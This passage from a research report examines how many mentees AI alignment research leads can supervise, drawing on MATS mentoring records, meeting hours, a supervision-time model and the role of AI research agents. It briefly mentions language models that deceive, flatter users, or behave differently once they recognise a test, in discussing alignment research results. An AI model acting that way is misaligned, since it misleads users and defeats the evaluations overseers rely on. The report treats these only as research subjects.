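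The change also appeared among researchers who had never published alone. Their solo papers stayed close to the subjects they had studied with co-authors, but covered a narrower range. Matsui argues that this is what one would expect if AI were doing the coding, data analysis and writing that co-authors used to do. It also fits Bianchini and Coroama's finding that fewer authors took part in each task after 2022. But Matsui accepts that the timing alone can't show that AI was the cause. Low-quality papers written largely by AI could also have increased the number of solo authors, particularly among preprints, where the rebound was largest.

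Machine learning teams do not seem to have become smaller on average, at least up to the end of 2025. Matsui found that growth in the average number of authors slowed or reversed in most fields, but in Maganur and Kejriwal's AI preprints the average rose from 5.32 in 2024 to 5.55 in 2025. The average for company papers fell from 8.04 to 7.73, a change well within the margin of error. The share of solo papers and the average number of authors can both rise if the remaining teams grow enough.

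None of these studies isolates the effect of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Agents became much more capable during 2025 and 2026, and papers often appear months after the work, so most of the available data are too early to show their effect. A good test would follow research groups that adopted agents at different times and record how many people worked on each project, including non-authors. It would also need to count each group's projects, because a leader whose projects need fewer people may start more projects instead of taking fewer mentees.

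A shift towards solo work could also reduce training. Matsui points out that junior researchers learn to write and analyse data by working with senior colleagues, who may now give those tasks to AI. Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such contact matters. People whose first computer science paper included an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those who started in a team of only newcomers. Selection probably explains part of that gap, since experienced researchers choose promising students and many members of the newcomer teams may never have planned a research career.

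### What author lists reveal about supervision

An author team is not a research group, so an average of five or six authors is little evidence of how many people one leader directs. Model reports are no more informative. An organisation of 3,000 would need four layers below its head if nobody directed more than eight people, and three if the limit were fifteen, but it could publish the same list of names in either case. Lists that identify team leads show more of the structure, but they do not record who reported to whom or how much help anyone received.

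A lead's full publication record is more useful than the length of any one author list for estimating how many people the lead supervises. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has often supervised it. Counting the different first authors on papers where a lead came last would give a rough idea of how many people that lead had recently directed. The count would miss mentees whose projects failed or were unfinished, and it would include some whom a colleague had supervised day to day. It also would not show whether the lead met each first author every week or read only the final draft.

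## Records of alignment mentoring programmes

Alignment mentoring programmes publish some information that author lists leave out, including how many mentees a research lead takes and how often they meet. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has published unusually detailed records. This nonprofit places newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. It used to call its mentees scholars and now calls them fellows.

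### Mentees per mentor

MATS has added mentors much faster than mentees. The table combines figures from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* and from its report on the winter 2023–24 programme.

| Programme | Mentees | Mentors | Mentees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The first ratio is uncertain, because the same report elsewhere gives 23 mentors, which would make it 2.7. The later ratios do not mean that most mentees have a lead to themselves, because two mentors who share three mentees average 1.5 each even if both follow all three. MATS counted co-mentors as one mentor when it described its winter 2024–25 programme. By that count, the median mentee shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other in summer 2024.

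Mentors would often take more mentees than MATS gives them. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 mentees, an average of 2.6 each, but MATS expected to admit only 80. Twelve outside advisers helped MATS choose the mentors and decide how many mentees each would get. In winter 2023–24, MATS allocated mentees according to how much one more would add under each mentor, up to the mentor's own limit. It might give an experienced mentor four mentees before giving a new mentor any, but it might also give a new mentor one before giving an experienced mentor an eighth. Groups at MATS are therefore small partly because of its budget and its judgement of how much each extra mentee would add.

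Other programmes publish less about group size. The AI company Anthropic began its Fellows Program with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work with its researchers for six months. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives the current length as four months. SPAR projects typically last three months and receive a combined 5 to 100 hours of work a week from everyone involved. Ten part-time mentees or two or three full-time ones could supply a hundred hours, so the number of mentees is a poor measure of how much work a SPAR mentor directs.

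Head counts also leave out earlier mentees who are still finishing their projects. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, mentees can apply to stay for another 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants succeeded. If a lead takes four new mentees every four months and two of each four stay for six more months, the lead would direct at least six people during each programme, though the earlier mentees should need less help.

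### Hours with a mentor

MATS tells mentees to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. In winter 2023–24, the median mentee reported 2.0 hours and the average was 3.0. Multiplying 3.0 by 63 mentees and dividing by the number of mentors gives about 8 to 9.5 hours a week for each mentor. This probably overstates the mentors' meeting time, because each mentee in a group meeting counted it separately, but it leaves out time mentors spent reading on their own.

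Mentors organise this time very differently. The table shows how much time a lead with four mentees would spend in regular meetings under the arrangements of four MATS streams (groups under one or more mentors). It leaves out messages, reading and unscheduled calls.

| Stream | Regular meetings | Lead's hours a week with four mentees |
|---|---|---|
| A theory stream on trust in AI systems | One hour with each mentee, plus a two-hour group meeting | 6 |
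| Neel Nanda | An hour and a half with each pair | 3 |
| Alex Turner | 45 minutes with each mentee, plus a team lunch | 3, plus lunch |
| Arthur Conmy | A one-hour group meeting | 1 |

Some streams fall outside this range. Stephen Casper's stream offers more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, according to MATS. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists one biosecurity mentor who offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warns that they will not debug code. Another offers 30 to 60 minutes but also expects a postdoc or doctoral student from their own group to give feedback about once a week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, mentees often get two or three hours and spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

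### Leads of large and small streams

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, and mentors alongside that job. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), Nanda describes a process that starts with about 32 candidates, who spend five weeks learning and trying out small projects. The best eight or so then work in pairs for 12 weeks. Nanda meets each of the four pairs for an hour and a half a week, which takes six hours in total. Nanda warns candidates that in the first phase "there's one of me and 30+ of you", so they have to organise their own learning.

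Nanda also explains how such limited contact can be enough. Choosing a problem, designing a decisive experiment and recognising a dead end are skills that take a long time to learn but little time to use. A lead can therefore guide several pairs on these decisions while the mentees write the code and run the experiments. The mentees must be able to work independently, so Nanda selects them through a research task of about 12 hours and then a two-week project. Five of the eight in one recent group had little experience of the field, but this selection meant they were far from typical newcomers.

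By 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 people and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. If everyone worked in pairs, that is a little over one paper per pair. Nearly all the mentees in recent groups had published a conference paper as joint first author. Nanda also helped eight to ten people write up their projects after they missed the final selection, so counting only the eight mentees understates the workload.

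Nanda had ten mentees in winter 2023–24 and nine at once in an earlier period covered by The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. The number has thus stayed at around eight to ten while MATS has grown. MATS's *Neel Nanda* jokes that Nanda "has spent far too much time having MATS scholars" but says he is keen to take more. The joke is hardly a report of overload and doesn't indicate that anyone's work suffered.

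Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, has relied more on other supervisors. According to *Aligning Language Models*, an older MATS description of Perez's stream, each project would have two to four full-time researchers and usually a closely involved, more experienced co-adviser. Perez gave feedback mainly in weekly project meetings. If each meeting lasted an hour, Perez could supervise four projects, with up to 16 people, in four hours a week. Perez also gave most newcomers well-defined projects and wanted only applicants with at least a 25% chance of staying on full-time afterwards. Both policies reduce the teaching a lead has to do for each finished project.

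Turner advertises a smaller, closer team as an alternative to a weekly half-hour call with a remote mentor. Alex Cloud, one of Turner's mentees in summer 2024, became a co-mentor in the next programme, so a lead can sometimes train a deputy within months.

Mentors' survey answers show strain more clearly than these accounts do. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors told MATS that another mentee would take time from their own projects. One said MATS staff gave mentees' projects a structure that the mentor "didn't quite have the ability or time for". People who felt too busy to mentor at all did not answer, so the survey probably understates how scarce time is among those who could lead.

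### Research managers and co-mentors

Research managers are MATS staff who help mentees plan and finish their projects. MATS made them a standard part of the programme after a trial in which a manager met each of Perez's mentees every week and sent Perez a summary of their progress and problems. In *About my Job*, a research manager in London estimates that each mentee takes 30 minutes of meetings and 60 minutes of follow-up a week, which includes commenting on drafts and preparing notes for mentors. At that rate, ten mentees would take 15 hours a week.

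Managers seem to provide extra help more than they free up mentors' time. Mentors in winter 2023–24 estimated that having a manager gave them an average of 8.9 more productive hours over ten weeks, with a median of 4. That is less than an hour a week, enough for at most one more mentee. Most mentors (57%) said they would probably not have spent time providing the same help themselves. Mentees estimated a larger average gain of 21 hours. They may also tell a manager about problems they would hide from a mentor, because mentors help decide whether they can stay on.

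Managers do not replace a lead's scientific judgement. When MATS asked mentors what skills their managers could improve, 40% suggested more research experience. Co-mentors are better placed to share the scientific decisions. In the Anthropic stream, each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions, and some projects also have co-mentors, who attend meetings as needed. Some co-mentors are as involved as the primary mentor, so two leads may spend time on the same project.

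### What happened to the mentees

In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, and said that 75% of alumni who had finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in its earlier groups produced papers. These are good results for short placements, but they do not show how many mentees a lead should take.

No published study compares alignment mentees' outcomes by how many mentees their lead had. The 31 analyses in MATS (2026), which cover five programmes, are mostly about selecting applicants, but some of their results matter for any future comparison. Mentors' average ratings of their mentees ranged only from 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 across programmes, and information from applications explained at most about 25% of the variation in ratings. Mentors also tended to rate a mentee similarly on every quality, which suggests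 that a general impression influenced all of their scores.

MATS could use mentor fixed effects to compare how each returning mentor's mentees did in years when the mentor had more or fewer mentees. The comparison would work better with an outside assessment of the research than with mentors' ratings, because a mentor with ten mentees may know too little about each to rate them accurately.

Selection makes the existing outcomes hard to interpret. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Many of those 120 would probably have done well without the programme. MATS also put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and the careers of those who never got a place would be a better comparison than the careers of newcomers in general.

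Voluntary surveys add another bias, because successful alumni have more reason to reply. MATS warns of this in its analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025. In that survey, 77% of respondents from its fourth to seventh programmes had published something since joining, compared with 36% from the eighth, which had just finished. A recent programme can look worse than an older one because its mentees have had less time to publish, even if they are just as good.

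Averages may also miss the most important outcomes. A MATS staff member thought it plausible that one to five people produced most of a programme's impact, and that nobody could judge this until 3 to 12 months later. If so, taking more mentees gives a lead more chances of finding an exceptional one, but having less time for each could keep that person from developing. Average papers per mentee would not show either effect.

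### An estimate of how many mentees a lead can direct

Under the model of limited supervision time, total output is highest with roughly *H*/(2*t*) mentees, where *H* is the lead's weekly supervision time and *t* is the minimum each mentee needs before supervision helps. Each mentee then gets 2*t* hours a week and reaches half of their potential.

For a part-time mentor, six hours is a reasonable value of *H*. Nanda's regular meetings take that long, and the survey from winter 2023–24 implies at most a few hours more. No programme has published a time record for a full-time lead, so the value of sixteen hours for a lead is an assumption. It is slightly above the 10 to 15 hours that a PI had left in the academic time budget, because alignment programmes raise the money for their mentees.

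Programmes record how much time mentees receive, but not how much they need. If mentors had chosen how many mentees to take so as to maximise total output, the median of 2.0 hours would imply a *t* of one hour, and the one to three hours that many mentees receive would imply a range of half an hour to an hour and a half. The true value could be lower, because MATS gave many mentors fewer mentees than they wanted. The programmes publish no separate figures for experienced researchers, so the estimate assumes that their *t* is half as large.

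| Lead | *H* | *t* | Mentees for highest total output | Range if *t* is 50% lower or higher | Mentees if each reaches three quarters of their potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, directing novices | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2–6 | 1 or 2 |
| Full-time, directing novices | 16 | 1 | 8 | 5–16 | 4 |
| Full-time, directing experienced researchers | 16 | 0.5 | 16 | 11–32 | 8 |

The last column suits a programme mainly meant to train people. Halving the number of mentees raises each one's output by half and lowers the total by only a quarter. The figures for experienced researchers are the least reliable, because these researchers would produce something without supervision and the model leaves out the effort of switching between sixteen projects.

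Senior deputies would let a full-time lead direct more novices. Suppose each deputy spends six hours a week supervising three novices. If the lead spends two hours a week with each deputy and half an hour checking each novice's project, each team takes three and a half hours of the lead's time. In sixteen hours, the lead could direct four deputies and twelve novices, or 16 people. If the lead spent only one hour with each deputy, the same sixteen hours would be enough for six deputies and eighteen novices, or 24 people. These figures assume that deputies can teach and choose sensible experiments, and a new programme may have few such people.

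The estimate of three for a part-time mentor is close to the 2.6 that prospective MATS mentors asked for. But Nanda directs eight people in the same six hours. That leaves 45 minutes for each, and under the model with *t* at one hour, none of them would produce anything. The discrepancy is probably partly because Nanda's selected mentees need less help. It is also because two people on one project share a meeting and a research question. If *t* applies to projects instead of people, six hours is enough for three projects, or six people in pairs. A lead should therefore count projects as well as people.

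The best number depends most on *t*. For a full-time lead of novices, raising *H* from 12 to 20 hours raises the best number from 6 to 10, while cutting *t* from an hour and a half to half an hour raises it from 5 to 16. A programme could learn more about *t* by randomly giving some projects longer weekly meetings and asking outside reviewers to compare the projects' progress.

### How far evidence from biology and industry applies

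A leader's time is limited in any field, but the numbers from biology and industry may not apply to alignment research. One difference is that alignment researchers disagree about which problems are worth working on. Nanda, for example, has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand models' internal workings, and now prefers more practical work. If a lead's approach is mistaken, every mentee's project may lose value. This is a reason to support many leads with different approaches, as MATS tries to do, even if a few leads could supervise the same number of people.

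Results in alignment are also hard to judge. A method that makes a model appear honest in tests may fail when the model recognises a test, and a conference accepting the paper doesn't prove that the method works. In British biology, each additional group member was associated with about two more papers over five years. Even if an alignment mentee added papers at the same rate, some might be useless or misleading. A lead who spends longer checking each result needs a higher *t*, and so fewer mentees than one would estimate from paper counts.

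Many alignment experiments need only a computer and access to a model, so a new mentee can start without laboratory space or a technician, but the computing can be expensive. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a MATS fellow describes asking, with a teammate, for $3,000 on top of a computing budget of $1,000 per person per week. For winter 2027, MATS offers technical mentees up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times their stipend. Such experiments can also finish quickly, and a mentee who brings new results every day may need more of a lead's time than a biology student waiting for cells to grow.

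Short placements make biology an even worse guide, because training takes up more of each placement and the lead has to repeat it with the next group. Katz and Allen's new industrial teams took a year and a half to reach their best ratings, and a MATS mentee who stays for another year will still have spent less time than that with the team. Keeping good mentees for longer might therefore raise output more than taking on additional ones.

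Much alignment research is done in companies and nonprofits, so the survival rates of academic trainees predict alignment mentees' careers poorly. But the rates give leads a reason to check whether some mentees are getting no attention.

### AI agents as research staff

AI agents can already do some of the work that a lead would otherwise give to mentees. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

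All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could find out whether a method worked without asking a lead. Choosing what to work on gives no such feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

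These results could mean that agents will free a lead's time. Mentees can ask an agent to find a bug or explain a technique, and save their meetings for questions that need the lead. If this cut *t* from an hour to half an hour, a full-time lead could direct sixteen novices instead of eight.

Agents may instead multiply the work a lead must judge. Suppose they let each mentee run three projects at once, and the lead needs half an hour a week to keep up with each project. The minimum weekly time per mentee rises to an hour and a half, and the best number of mentees falls from eight to five. The group would have about sixteen projects instead of eight, so it might produce more research while training fewer people.

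The right reading probably depends on the kind of problem. If a failure can be measured reliably, a lead can let agents try many methods and examine only the best. Otherwise, someone has to read the proposals. At 15 minutes each, a hundred proposals would take 25 hours, more than the full-time lead spends on supervision in a week. A model could compare the proposals in pairs and discard one from each, but at 60% accuracy it would discard the better one in two pairs out of five.

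For now, this favours the second reading for much of alignment research, because the help Nanda describes giving mentees is largely with choosing problems and weighing evidence. If people agree with the experts' labels only 77% of the time, even a lead with very few mentees will sometimes choose the wrong project when working alone, and a second opinion from a co-mentor may help more than another hour of the lead's time.
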